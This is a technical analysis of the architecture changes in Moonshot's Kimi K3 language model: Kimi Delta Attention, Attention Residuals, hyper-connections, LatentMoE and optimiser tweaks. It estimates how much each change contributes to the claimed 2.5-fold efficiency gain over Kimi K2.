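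*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University and OpenBMB, compared full attention with six hybrids and found almost no difference in loss. Each hybrid had equal numbers of full-attention layers and layers that need less compute. Three of the hybrids used Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet for the second kind of layer. The other three used sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the most recent 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. The researchers trained models with 15 to 104 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter. They fitted a scaling law for each design and used it to predict the loss of a 477-million-parameter model.

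The predicted curves of all six hybrids closely overlapped with that of full attention, including the one whose lower-compute layers could attend to only 128 tokens. Average loss on ordinary text therefore evidently depends very little on what those layers can retain from earlier text.

This result conflicts with Moonshot's less than it may appear to. A multiplier of 1.16 requires a loss difference of only about 0.8%, and curves that close can look the same on a graph. Qiao and colleagues also didn't test KDA, and their models were smaller and trained on more tokens per parameter. Their study is still evidence against a large gain from the general approach of replacing full-attention layers with ones that use less compute.

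KDA may do somewhat better than the layers in that study. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a Yandex model that uses KDA and has 80 billion total and about 3 billion active parameters. When Yandex replaced Gated DeltaNet with KDA in test models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, loss fell by about 0.02. Scores rose by 2 to 6 points in mathematics and by 5 points on MMLU-Pro. At a loss of 2.0, using Moonshot's exponent for full attention, that fall in loss corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.2.

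This is useful independent support for KDA, but the baseline was another hybrid, not full attention. Qiao and colleagues found that a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet only equals full attention in loss. If that holds here, the gain of 0.02 over the hybrid is also a gain over full attention, and it is close to the 0.017 gap between Moonshot's curves where the multiplier is 1.16. The three results come from different data and model sizes, so the match is only rough.

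Yandex also compared the effects of architecture and data. It trained four versions of its model on 2 trillion tokens each. The first used an older setup based on Qwen3-Next, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and each later version added one group of changes. New data raised the average benchmark score from 63.0 to 67.0. The new architecture, which included KDA and Attention Residuals, then raised it to 68.6, and new hyperparameters raised it to 69.1. The new data contributed more than twice as much as the new architecture, though the older setup was already a hybrid.

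Small implementation choices can matter more than the choice between linear and full attention. Han and colleagues lowered training loss by about 0.04 just by changing how the forgetting rates in Lightning Attention vary across heads. That is more than twice the gap between Moonshot's curves at a multiplier of 1.16. In Moonshot's ablations, changing KDA's output gate from a sigmoid to a swish raised validation perplexity from 5.65 to 5.81, enough to make KDA worse than full attention. Published comparisons of a new layer with an old one therefore depend heavily on how much work went into each layer.

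### Recall depends on the full-attention layers

The attention layers differ more clearly on tests of recall. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, trained 72 models to study this, half with 340 million parameters on 20 billion tokens and half with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They tested six types of linear layer, including Gated DeltaNet but not KDA, with between three and 24 linear layers per full-attention layer. They also tested purely linear models and full-attention baselines.

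On six tests of general language ability, the ratio made almost no difference. Most of the 1.3-billion-parameter models averaged between 55% and 57%, and the full-attention baseline scored 54.8%. The best hybrids reached 56.5%, but they were the best of several ratios for each layer, so comparing them with a single baseline overstates their advantage.

Recall, which the study measured with RULER, changed a great deal. Purely linear models scored roughly 10 to 35%, compared with about 42% for full attention. Reducing the number of linear layers per full-attention layer from 24 to three nearly doubled recall, and with three, most designs came close to the full-attention score or passed it. Wang and colleagues recommend three to six linear layers per full-attention layer. They also found that the best linear layer on its own was not always the best in a hybrid, so tests of purely linear models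 are a poor guide to how a layer will perform in a model like K3.

Purely linear models are weaker partly because their memory has a fixed size. A memory of B bits has at most 2^B states, so it can't distinguish more than 2^B texts. If each token is chosen at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, a model can reproduce at most B / log₂V tokens from that memory, whatever its update rule or training. One KDA head in K3 holds 16,384 numbers, or about 262,000 bits at 16 bits each. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, that is enough for about 15,000 random tokens, and interference between keys lowers the practical limit much further.

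Qiao and colleagues tested which layers of their hybrids carried distant information. They limited either the full-attention layers or the other layers to roughly the last 2,048 tokens. Limiting the full-attention layers made predictions on long documents much worse, while limiting the other layers had little effect, even when those layers were Gated DeltaNet, whose state can in principle carry information from any distance. They then hid a fact in a long text and trained a simple classifier on each layer's output to identify it. The classifier's accuracy rose almost only at the full-attention layers.

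The less compute-intensive layers still affected how quickly the models learned to retrieve distant information. Hybrids with a 2,048-token window learned this slowest, apparently because the window already contained most of the information needed to predict the next token, so training did little to make the full-attention layers look further back. With enough training, the designs performed similarly on long text.

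The same study supports Moonshot's finding about position signals. At 0.66 billion total parameters and about 100 billion training tokens, a hybrid with a 128-token window scored 46.1% on RULER, slightly below full attention's 47.2%. Removing the position signal from the hybrid's full-attention layers raised its score to 52.9% and hardly changed its loss. Some of linear attention's apparent advantage on long texts may therefore come from better full-attention layers.

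Results on recall conflict. Wang and colleagues found almost no recall in hybrids built on RetNet, which forgets at a fixed rate, and they describe Lightning Attention as the same mechanism. Yet inclusionAI built competitive long-context models with Lightning Attention. Forgetting rates are a likely reason for the difference, given how much they affected loss in inclusionAI's tests. Wang and colleagues also trained only on 4,096-token texts and used models no larger than 1.3 billion parameters.

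Loss can also be a poor guide to benchmark scores. While tuning learning rates and batch sizes, Yandex ranked its trial models by loss and by average benchmark score. Agreement between the two rankings was only 42% when Yandex measured loss on held-out training documents, but above 90% when it used code or benchmark text chosen for the purpose. The trials did not vary the attention layers, but they show that a small difference in held-out loss does not always predict which model will score higher.

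### Converting a trained model

Some researchers start from a trained full-attention model and replace most of its attention layers with linear ones. A linear attention layer also computes queries, keys and values, so it can start from the old layer's parameters for these. The rest of the model, including the feed-forward parts, carries over unchanged. The researchers then train the hybrid for a relatively short time to match the original model's outputs.

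In *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024), Junxiong Wang, Daniele Paliotta and colleagues used this method to turn Llama models into hybrids with Mamba layers. A hybrid that kept a quarter of the attention layers performed about as well as the original on chat benchmarks. Evidently, the parameters that survived the conversion held most of what the original had learned, and the model could use that knowledge without full attention in every layer.

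Such results are weak evidence of how efficiently a hybrid learns from scratch, because training it to match the original model's outputs is itself distillation. Chat benchmarks also don't test whether the hybrid has kept its recall over long texts, where the differences in the experiments above were largest.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax scaled up hybrid attention before Moonshot did. Its MiniMax-01, released in January 2025, had more than 400 billion parameters and used Lightning Attention in seven of every eight layers. But in October 2025, the same month Moonshot published *Kimi Linear*, MiniMax released M2 with full attention in every layer.

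MiniMax explained that its earlier hybrid had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but its weaknesses in multi-step reasoning became clear at larger scale. It also considered the software for linear attention less mature, including support for storing the state at low precision and reusing results from earlier prompts. This second reason concerns the cost of running a model, not how efficiently it learns.

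MiniMax's experience is a reason for caution about small experiments, because the weakness it described appeared at a larger scale and on harder tasks than most of the published comparisons cover. It is not direct evidence against KDA, because Lightning Attention cannot overwrite an old value and MiniMax-01 had half K3's share of full-attention layers. K3 shows that a hybrid can perform well with 2.8 trillion parameters, but we can't tell how much the hybrid design contributed without a full-attention model of the same size and training.

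### How much the attention change is worth

For pre-training on short texts, these experiments support a compute multiplier of about 1.0 to 1.25 for the attention change alone. The low end fits the overlapping curves of Qiao and colleagues and the extrapolation of Moonshot's curves to K2's compute. Moonshot's 1.16 is the best single estimate because it comes from comparing a KDA hybrid with well-tuned full attention. That comparison is also nearly the same as the change Moonshot made between K2, which used MLA throughout, and K3.

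The high end of the estimate also counts the arithmetic that KDA saves. At 8,192 tokens, K3's layout saves about 7%, which raises the multiplier from 1.16 to about 1.25 (1.16 / 0.93). That saving may not shorten training much in practice, since *Kimi Linear* found that the hybrid and full attention process prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens at about the same speed. Even with a multiplier of 1.25 for attention, K3's other changes would have to double training efficiency to reach the claimed factor of 2.5.

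## How new residual connections work and how much compute they save

K3's other major architectural change is to the residual connection. In Moonshot's experiments, this change had a compute multiplier of about 1.25, slightly more than the 1.16 for the attention layers. An outside test of a related design found a gain of about the same size. All of these experiments used far less compute than K3's training, and it is unclear from the published curves whether the gain grows with scale.

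### The fixed sum and its side effect

The attention part and the feed-forward part of a layer each add their own output to the running sum, so it is easier to count them separately, as sublayers. K3's 93 layers contain 186 sublayers. If v_0 is the token's original vector and v_i is the output of sublayer i, the input to sublayer l is:

h_l = v_0 + v_1 + … + v_(l−1)

Deep networks train poorly without residual connections. In *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026), a model with 124 million parameters reached a held-out loss of 4.58 with them and 7.58 without them.

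The drawback is that the sum keeps growing. Most current models rescale this vector to a standard size before each sublayer uses it, so an output's influence depends on its share of the sum. If every output has length 1, the sum after 100 sublayers has length 100 when the outputs all point the same way and length 10 when they are all perpendicular. The next output is then only 1% or 10% as long as the sum, so a late sublayer can gain influence only by producing larger outputs.

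*Attention Residuals* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot's Kimi Team, shows this in a model with 48 billion parameters, where the outputs grew steadily with depth. The report also points out that a sublayer receives only the total, so layer 30, for example, cannot separate what layer 3 computed from everything added since.

### Attention over depth

Attention Residuals (AttnRes) apply the softmax from full attention to the outputs of earlier sublayers instead of to earlier tokens:

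Score: s_i = w_l · RMSNorm(v_i), for every earlier output i

Weight: α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Input: h_l = Σ_i α_i v_i

Each sublayer has its own learned vector w_l, which is the same for every token, but the weights differ from token to token because the outputs v_i do. RMSNorm rescales each output to a standard size, which stops a sublayer from getting a high score just by producing large numbers. With three earlier outputs and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Because the weights sum to one, h_l is a weighted average and does not grow with depth. Moonshot sets every w_l to zero at the start of training, so all earlier outputs begin with equal weight.

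In the trained models, each sublayer gives the most weight to the output of the one just before it. The token's original vector also keeps a noticeable weight throughout, and a few sublayers draw on specific ones much earlier in the network.

In Moonshot's tests on a 16-layer model, AttnRes lowered the loss to 1.737, from 1.766 with plain residual connections. Limiting each sublayer to the last eight outputs and the original vector gave 1.764, so nearly all of the gain depends on access to distant sublayers. Replacing the scores with learned weights that are the same for every token gave 1.749. More than half of the gain therefore came from learning the weights, and the rest from adapting them to each token.

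### Blocks make it affordable

Full AttnRes has to keep the output of every sublayer available to all later ones. This adds little overhead in a small training run, which stores those outputs anyway. In a large run, developers split the layers across many GPUs and discard most of the outputs to save memory, so Full AttnRes would require them to keep all the outputs and send them from one group of GPUs to the next.

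Block AttnRes reduces this overhead by dividing the sublayers into about eight blocks. Within a block, outputs add up as usual. Each sublayer then applies the softmax to the sums of the completed blocks, the current block's partial sum and the token's original vector. In the 16-layer model, eight blocks reached a loss of 1.746, keeping about 70% of Full AttnRes's gain. A single block, which allows only the original vector to be weighted separately, lowered the loss to 1.757. With eight blocks, a model as deep as K3 would sum the outputs of about 23 sublayers in each block, compared with six in the largest model in Moonshot's report.

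Moonshot measured less than 4% extra training time for Block AttnRes and less than 2% extra delay when running the model. The delay is small because w_l doesn't depend on the text, so the software can score the completed blocks for all the sublayers of the next block at once. This means it reads the stored sums once per block instead of once per sublayer. Long prompts need extra memory, about 15 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens, but Moonshot cuts this to under 0.3 gigabytes per GPU by splitting the sums across eight GPUs and processing the prompt in pieces.

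### Hyper-connections

ByteDance researchers had already tried another way to widen the residual path. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced the single running sum with several parallel ones, called streams. Each sublayer reads a weighted combination of the streams and writes its output back to each stream with a separate weight. A small mixing matrix also blends the streams with one another at every sublayer. For streams x_1 to x_n, a sublayer F computes:

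Read: u = Σ_s p_s x_s

Mix and write: new x_s = Σ_r M_sr x_r + q_s F(u)

The model learns the read weights p, the write weights q and the mixing matrix M. F still works on a single vector of the usual size, so four streams add very little arithmetic.

The mixing can make training unstable because its effects compound. If each matrix enlarges the signal by 14%, the signal is about 2,600 times as large after 60 sublayers. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from DeepSeek, reports amplification of up to about 3,000 times in a model with 27 billion parameters. The model's loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps.

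DeepSeek's solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires M to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to one. For example, if two streams hold the values 10 and 2, a matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) changes them to 7.6 and 4.4. The total is still 12, and neither value exceeds the original maximum. A product of such matrices meets the same conditions, so these limits hold at any depth. DeepSeek approximates the constraint by making all entries positive and then rescaling the rows and columns in turn, 20 times. Although imperfect, the approximation lowered the largest amplification from about 3,000 to 1.6.

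In the 27-billion-parameter model, mHC lowered the final loss by 0.021 compared with plain residual connections. The average score on eight benchmarks rose from 53.1 to 57.6, and the MMLU score rose from 59.0 to 63.4. The loss advantage shrank only slightly as models grew from 3 billion to 27 billion parameters. Training took 6.7% longer. DeepSeek later built mHC into its V4 models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

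In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of mHC matter by training models with 15 billion total and 1 billion active parameters. The loss was 1.678 with plain residual connections, 1.659 with mHC, and 1.660 with mHC but no mixing between streams. The constraint therefore seems to stabilize training by removing most of what mixing contributed, with the remaining gain coming from the extra streams and the learned reading and writing. According to Zhang and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4 preview already omits the mixing.

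The same study found that mHC added 7 to 27% to training time but less than 1% to the FLOP count. The extra time goes into moving four streams in and out of memory at every sublayer. In its report, Moonshot cites lower memory traffic as an advantage of Block AttnRes, which by its count moves 5.5 numbers per sublayer for each number in the vector, compared with 34 for mHC and 3 for a plain residual connection. But the figure of 34 is for mHC without optimised software. Zhang and colleagues count 18 for an optimised version and 9 for their own simplified design, which added only 2.4% to training time at the largest width they tested.

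### Working out the 1.25 multiplier

Moonshot measured the efficiency gain from AttnRes with five model sizes, from 194 to 528 million active parameters, trained on 39 to 119 billion tokens. Every model had K3's type of hybrid attention, so the gain comes on top of any gain from KDA. As in its attention experiments, Moonshot tuned the training settings only for the older design, which probably makes the gain look slightly smaller than it is. The fitted curves for held-out loss are:

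L_plain = 1.891·C^(−0.057)

L_block = 1.870·C^(−0.058)

C is again in petaFLOP/s-days. Moonshot compares the two curves at C = 5.6, near the largest budget in the experiment:

L_plain = 1.891 × 5.6^(−0.057) ≈ 1.714

L_block = 1.870 × 5.6^(−0.058) ≈ 1.692

m = (1.714 / 1.692)^(1/0.057) ≈ 1.25

A loss 1.3% lower is thus worth 25% more compute. If training takes 4% longer, the gain per GPU-hour is about 1.20.

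The report also lists the measured loss of each model, including models trained with *mHC-lite* (2026), a version of mHC that avoids the repeated rescaling. The last two columns below show those losses converted into multipliers with the same exponent of 0.057.

| Active parameters | Loss, plain | Loss, Block AttnRes | Loss, mHC-lite | Multiplier, Block AttnRes | Multiplier, mHC-lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
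| 194 million | 1.931 | 1.909 | 1.906 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| 241 million | 1.895 | 1.875 | 1.869 | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| 296 million | 1.829 | 1.809 | 1.807 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 436 million | 1.766 | 1.746 | 1.747 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| 528 million | 1.719 | 1.693 | 1.694 | 1.31 | 1.29 |

Block AttnRes and mHC-lite reach nearly the same loss, so Moonshot's design has no clear advantage over DeepSeek's on that measure. At the same exponent, the results of Zhang and colleagues correspond to a multiplier of 1.22 for mHC. DeepSeek's loss reduction of 0.021 corresponds to a multiplier between 1.20 and 1.24 if the loss with plain residual connections was between 1.7 and 2.0. Three groups using different data have therefore found similar gains, so the multiplier of 1.25 is unlikely to be a product of Moonshot's setup.

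A model designed around AttnRes might gain more. Moonshot trained 25 model shapes with each kind of residual connection, all with the same compute and number of active parameters. AttnRes had the lower loss in every shape, and its best shape was deeper and narrower than the best shape for plain residual connections. The best losses were 1.802 with AttnRes and 1.847 with plain connections, which corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.5. But these were very small training runs, and Moonshot notes that deeper models are slower to run.

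### Extending the curves to frontier scale

Because the two exponents differ, the fitted multiplier depends on compute:

m = (1.891 / 1.870)^(1/0.057) · C^(0.058/0.057 − 1) ≈ 1.22·C^0.0175

At 100,000 petaFLOP/s-days, roughly three times the compute used to pre-train K2, the formula gives a compute multiplier of about 1.5. K3 would reach that amount of compute after training on about 14 trillion tokens. A developer could cite the formula as evidence that AttnRes is equivalent to 50% more compute at frontier scale, twice the 25% found in the experiments.

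The increase comes entirely from a difference of 0.001 between two rounded exponents. The exponent printed as 0.057 could be between 0.0565 and 0.0575, and the one printed as 0.058 could be between 0.0575 and 0.0585, so the true difference could be anywhere from zero to 0.002. The next table varies only the exponents, within those limits, and keeps the losses at 5.6 petaFLOP/s-days the same.

| Compute (petaFLOP/s-days) | Exponents equal | Exponents as printed | Largest difference that rounding allows |
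|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| 290 (the 48-billion-parameter test) | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.44 |
| 34,000 (K2's pre-training) | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.71 |
| 100,000 | 1.25 | 1.49 | 1.78 |

More decimal places would remove the rounding problem but not the measurement noise. The multipliers at the four smaller sizes show no upward trend, so the steeper slope depends mostly on the largest pair of models. The multiplier for mHC-lite also jumps at that size, which suggests the plain model there was slightly worse than usual. If the largest Block AttnRes model had finished with a loss of 1.699 instead of 1.693, its multiplier would have been 1.23, in line with the others.

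The printed curves also imply, implausibly, that Block AttnRes would overtake Full AttnRes (1.865·C^(−0.057)) above about 15 petaFLOP/s-days, although Block AttnRes is a coarser version of the same method. Moonshot's fits for hybrid attention had an exponent difference of similar size in the opposite direction, which made the extrapolated gain disappear at K2's compute. Neither extrapolation is reliable. Estimating the AttnRes multiplier at 100,000 petaFLOP/s-days to within 10% would require knowing the difference between the exponents to within about 0.0006, which in practice means training much larger pairs of models.

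### The 48-billion-parameter test

Moonshot also trained one larger pair of models with Kimi Linear's architecture and size, each on 1.4 trillion tokens, as Kimi Linear was. The model with Block AttnRes had lower held-out loss throughout training than the one with plain residual connections, but the report doesn't convert the difference into a compute multiplier.

| Benchmark | Plain residual | Block AttnRes |
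|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 36.9 | 44.4 |
| Math (competition problems) | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 59.1 | 62.2 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 79.6 | 82.5 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 81.7 | 82.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 83.2 | 83.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Mean of all 15 tests | 68.9 | 70.8 |

The AttnRes model scored higher on 14 of the 15 tests and tied on MMLU-Pro. Moonshot suggests that AttnRes helps most with multi-step reasoning, citing its 7.5-point lead on GPQA-Diamond. That lead is less certain than it looks because the test has only 198 questions, so 7.5 points is about 15 questions. Random variation in which questions were chosen is enough on its own to give each score a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 3.1-point lead on HumanEval is five of its 164 problems.

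Other experiments show how much benchmark scores can vary between nearly identical models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, mHC with and without mixing differed by only 0.001 in loss but by 2.7 points on MATH. Moonshot's plain model follows the design and recipe of its Kimi Linear model from October 2025, but its reported MMLU-Pro score is 52.2, compared with 51.0 for Kimi Linear. Some of that gap may come from a change in how Moonshot ran the test. AttnRes raised scores by 1.9 points on average and lowered none, which is still good evidence that it helps at this size, but the differences on individual benchmarks are weak evidence of where it helps.

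Loss is less noisy. In the reproducibility study, the plain model's loss had a standard deviation of 0.012, or 0.26%, across five random starting points. If the loss of Moonshot's models varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.37%, which corresponds to 6 or 7% in the multiplier. That is too small to explain a gain of 25%, especially one that appears at all five model sizes, but large enough to explain the jump at the largest size.

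### Outside tests of Attention Residuals

Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, reimplemented Full AttnRes and compared it with plain residual connections at three sizes. On text rich in science and code, Full AttnRes lowered the loss by 0.060 at 100 million parameters, 0.121 at 350 million and 0.134 at 1 billion. It also beat hyper-connections at every size. These gains are several times larger than Moonshot's, but the two larger models were each trained on only about 0.66 billion tokens. That is less than one token per parameter for the largest model, while Moonshot used about 200 per active parameter. The results may mainly show that AttnRes speeds up early training, and the gains may appear to grow with size because the larger models had less training per parameter.

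On ordinary web text, the same method helped at 100 million parameters but did worse than plain residual connections at 1 billion. Luo and colleagues started the vectors w_l at random values in those runs, but Moonshot says they must start at zero. The failure therefore suggests that the method is sensitive to its setup, and is weaker evidence against the method itself.

Luo and colleagues also show how much a multiplier can depend on the assumed exponent. For their own variant, which lets different parts of the vector use different weights, an exponent of 0.089 fitted to their training curves gives multipliers of 1.3 to 1.8. For the same losses, an exponent of 0.053 gives 1.5 to 2.6, and 0.15 gives 1.15 to 1.4. Even with optimised software, models with these residual connections trained at only 55 to 88% of the normal speed, which at the low end would cancel most of the gain. Block AttnRes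 is meant to avoid this slowdown.

AttnRes works less well when added to an already trained model than when used from the start of training. *Open Attention Residuals*, an open reimplementation, found that adding it by fine-tuning lowered the loss by at most 0.022, while training with it from the start gained about three times as much. *AttnRes-50*, an informal attempt to use it for image classification, found no benefit.

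Part of the gain from all these designs may come simply from stopping the running sum from growing. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) reports a compute multiplier of 1.30 for another multi-part design, tested in models of 70 to 626 million parameters. A reduced version that only rescaled the vector between groups of layers also lowered the loss consistently. If so, a developer whose older models already controlled that growth would gain less from Attention Residuals than Moonshot's comparison suggests.

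## What makes up the 2.5-fold efficiency gain claimed for Kimi K3

Moonshot's multipliers of 1.16 for its new attention layers and 1.25 for its new residual connections multiply to 1.45. The company claims a 2.5-fold gain for K3, so other changes must account for a further factor of about 1.7. Moonshot has described many of these changes, but its announcement gives only an overall efficiency figure.

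### The claim and how Moonshot measured it

In its announcement, Moonshot AI attributed a roughly 2.5-fold improvement in "overall scaling efficiency" over Kimi K2 to the new architecture and "refined training and data recipes", and it credits the same combination in the abstract of the technical report. But on the model card, it lists the figure under "New Architecture" and mentions only Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), Attention Residuals (AttnRes) and the sparser experts. People who read only the card may credit the architecture with gains that came partly from data and training settings.

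Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, a detailed account of the technical report, says that Moonshot compared the two recipes on held-out validation data and found that K3's reached the same loss with about 2.5 times fewer FLOP. The figure is therefore a compute multiplier for pre-training.

Moonshot retuned the batch size, learning rate, number of tokens per parameter and model shape for K3, because settings that suit one architecture may not suit another. In its separate tests of KDA and AttnRes, it had reused the older design's settings. Retuning allows the comparison to capture K3's full advantage, but it also means the 2.5-fold figure includes any gain from better settings. The comparison is fair only if Moonshot tuned K2's settings as thoroughly, and Neurohive mentions retuning only for K3.

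Moonshot compared two learning-rate schedules. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it near the end. A cosine schedule lowers it gradually from early on, so it is about halfway down by the middle of the run. Moonshot searched for the best settings for each schedule separately, because shared settings would favour whichever schedule they suited better. Even with separate tuning, cosine gave the lower final loss. If the K2 curve used WSD and the K3 curve used cosine, the schedule accounts for part of the 2.5-fold gain.

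Neither the announcement nor Neurohive's account gives the size of the test runs or the exponents Moonshot fitted. Both matter for applying the result to K3, because even a small difference in exponents changes the multiplier at larger scale.

### K2 and K3 side by side

K3 is larger than K2 in almost every respect except the width of the vector that passes between layers. The K2 figures below come from *Kimi K2* and Neurohive, and the K3 figures come from Moonshot AI and the K3 model card.

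| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active parameters | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Vector width | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Attention heads per layer | 64 | 96 |
| Attention | MLA in every layer | 69 KDA layers, 24 gated MLA layers |
| Experts per layer | 384 | 896 |
| Experts used per token | 8 | 16 |
| Maximum text length in tokens | 128,000 | 1,048,576 |

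K3 has more layers than K2 but is no wider, so it is deeper in proportion to its width. Moonshot's experiments with AttnRes favoured that kind of shape, so some of K3's gain may come from combining AttnRes with the added depth.

### Stable LatentMoE

Moonshot describes K3's expert layers as sparser than K2's, but the difference is modest. K3 uses one in 56 of its experts for each token, compared with one in 48 for K2. Measured by parameters, K3 is less sparse, with about 27 total parameters for each active one, compared with 32 in K2. The K2 team found that adding experts at fixed compute lowers the loss, which jianyuh calls a sparsity scaling law, but this can explain only a small part of the 2.5-fold gain.

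The larger change is in how the experts work. In a conventional mixture of experts, each selected expert receives the token's full vector. LatentMoE compresses the vector first, runs the experts on the compressed version and expands their combined output. For a token vector x, K3 computes:

Compress: z = W_down x, from 7,168 numbers to 3,584

Combine: u = Σ_i p_i E_i(z), over the 16 selected experts

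Expand: y = W_up RMSNorm(u), back to 7,168 numbers

Here E_i is an expert and p_i is the weight the router gives it. Every token also uses two more experts, which still work on the full vector.

Compression lets K3 double the number of experts per token without sending more data between GPUs. For each token, K2 sends 7,168 numbers to each of 8 experts and K3 sends 3,584 to each of 16, so both send 57,344 in total. Choosing more experts from a larger pool raises the number of possible combinations in each layer from about 10¹⁶ to nearly 10³⁴, so the model can specialise more finely.

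It also saves arithmetic. Each of K3's experts has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, or 33 million parameters, so the 16 selected experts contribute about 49 billion active parameters across the 92 layers that have them. At full width they would contribute 97 billion, and K3 would have about 148 billion active parameters instead of 104 billion. But an expert with half the parameters can also store less, so this saving is not itself a compute multiplier.

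*LatentMoE* (2026), the NVIDIA paper that introduced the design, argues that developers should judge expert layers by accuracy per parameter as well as accuracy per FLOP, because memory and communication often limit performance when a model is in use. Raschka describes K3's version as essentially the same as the one in Nemotron 3 Ultra. Moonshot's announcement doesn't compare the loss of LatentMoE with that of the conventional experts in K2.

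Moonshot mainly added protection against instability. A token now passes through nearly four matrix multiplications in a row, and at K3's size the values can grow out of control. The RMSNorm step before expansion rescales them to a standard size. Moonshot also replaced SwiGLU, a common activation function that multiplies two branches of an expert's computation, so that if both branches reach 50, the product is 2,500.

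K3's replacement, SiTU-GLU, limits each branch with a scaled tanh of the form β·tanh(x/β). With β = 4, an input of 1 becomes 0.98, while an input of 40 becomes 4. The limits for the two branches are 4 and 25, so their product cannot exceed 100. Moonshot AI says the function improves activation control but gives no separate loss figure for it. If activations rarely grow out of control in small models, the function would add little to a multiplier measured on small runs, even if K3 could not have been trained without it.

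### Keeping 896 experts busy

Without correction, a router tends to send too many tokens to some experts and too few to others. The rest of the computation has to wait for the overloaded experts, and the underused ones learn little. A common solution is to add a bias to each expert's router score and adjust it by a small fixed step after each batch. This corrects the load slowly, but larger steps make it swing back and forth.

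Quantile Balancing calculates the bias directly. If a batch has m tokens and each token uses k of n experts, every expert should receive mk/n tokens, which for K3 is one token in 56. For each expert, the method ranks the tokens by how far their scores for that expert are above or below the selection cutoff, then shifts those scores so that only the target number stay above it.

Suppose an expert should receive two of eight tokens, and the margins between its scores and the cutoff are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.6. Without an adjustment, the four tokens with positive margins would go to this expert. Quantile Balancing subtracts the third-largest margin, 0.2, from all eight scores, which leaves two tokens above the cutoff. *MoE World Tour* derives this rule by treating balancing as an optimisation problem whose minimum lies at this point in the ranking.

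In K3, changing one expert's bias also changes the cutoffs for the others, so the loads take a few training steps to settle. Sorting the scores of millions of tokens across many machines would be slow, so each machine counts how many of its scores fall into each of 1,000 ranges, and the system combines the counts.

Much of the benefit of Quantile Balancing is probably in speed. Moonshot also built MoonEP, software that gives every GPU the same number of tokens by keeping duplicate copies of some experts. Neither improvement reduces the FLOP count, so neither would raise the 2.5-fold figure unless better-trained experts also lowered the loss. The announcement has no ablation that measures Quantile Balancing's effect on loss.

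### Per-Head Muon

K2 already used Muon. What is new in K3 is how the optimiser treats attention heads.

The Muon optimiser keeps a running average of recent gradients for each parameter matrix. Before applying this average as an update, Muon adjusts it to be about equally strong in every direction it contains, so that a few directions with large gradients don't dominate. But an attention layer stores the parameters of all its heads together, and when Muon adjusts their updates as one matrix, one head's update can weaken another's.

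Suppose two heads need to change in the same direction, but the gradient for head A is 100 times as large as that for head B. If Muon adjusts them together, head A receives an update of size 1 and head B one of about 0.01. Per-Head Muon splits the matrix by head and adjusts each part separately, so both receive an update of size 1. Moonshot AI says this makes learning more adaptive at scale, but doesn't report in the announcement how much the change lowers the loss.

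### Data

*Kimi K2* describes generating synthetic data so that the model could learn more from a limited supply of good text. One method is rephrasing, in which a language model rewrites a passage in several ways so that the training data repeats the facts in different words. Because K2 already used synthetic data, only later improvements to such data can count towards the 2.5-fold gain.

Moonshot published its data collection methods for K3 but not the datasets, according to Neurohive. One method produces long training texts by rearranging and joining documents and tasks, so that the model has to gather information from across the whole text. This probably helps K3 use its million-token context, but would have little effect on average loss over ordinary text. The announcement does not separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture.

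Data also complicates the measurement. If the new training mix resembles the validation text more closely, the loss falls even if the model hasn't become more capable in general. Using validation text from a different distribution, as Moonshot did in its *Kimi Linear* ablations, reduces this problem. The 2.5-fold figure would also leave out the compute used for any stronger model that wrote some of the new training text.

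### Dividing up the gain

The table lists the changes and any separate multiplier in Moonshot's component papers, its announcement or the detailed accounts of the K3 report.

| Change from K2 to K3 | Separate multiplier | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| KDA in most attention layers | 1.16 | Yandex found lower loss than with Gated DeltaNet |
| Attention Residuals | 1.25 | Similar gains from related designs at DeepSeek and elsewhere |
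| Stable LatentMoE | None | More experts at fixed compute lowered loss in K2's experiments |
| SiTU-GLU | None | Caps activations at 100 |
| Quantile Balancing | None | Balances the load within a few steps |
| Per-Head Muon | None | Muon beat AdamW, but K2 already had Muon |
| Cosine schedule | None | Lower final loss than WSD after separate tuning |
| Data and other settings | None | Included in the overall figure |

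KDA and AttnRes, the first two rows of the table, together account for a factor of 1.45. Dividing 2.5 by 1.45 leaves a factor of 1.72 for the remaining changes. Because these factors multiply, the credit can be divided fairly using their logarithms. KDA accounts for 16% of the logarithm of 2.5, AttnRes for 24% and the remaining changes for about 60%. On this estimate, the two designs that Moonshot presents as the backbone of K3 supplied less than half of its efficiency gain.

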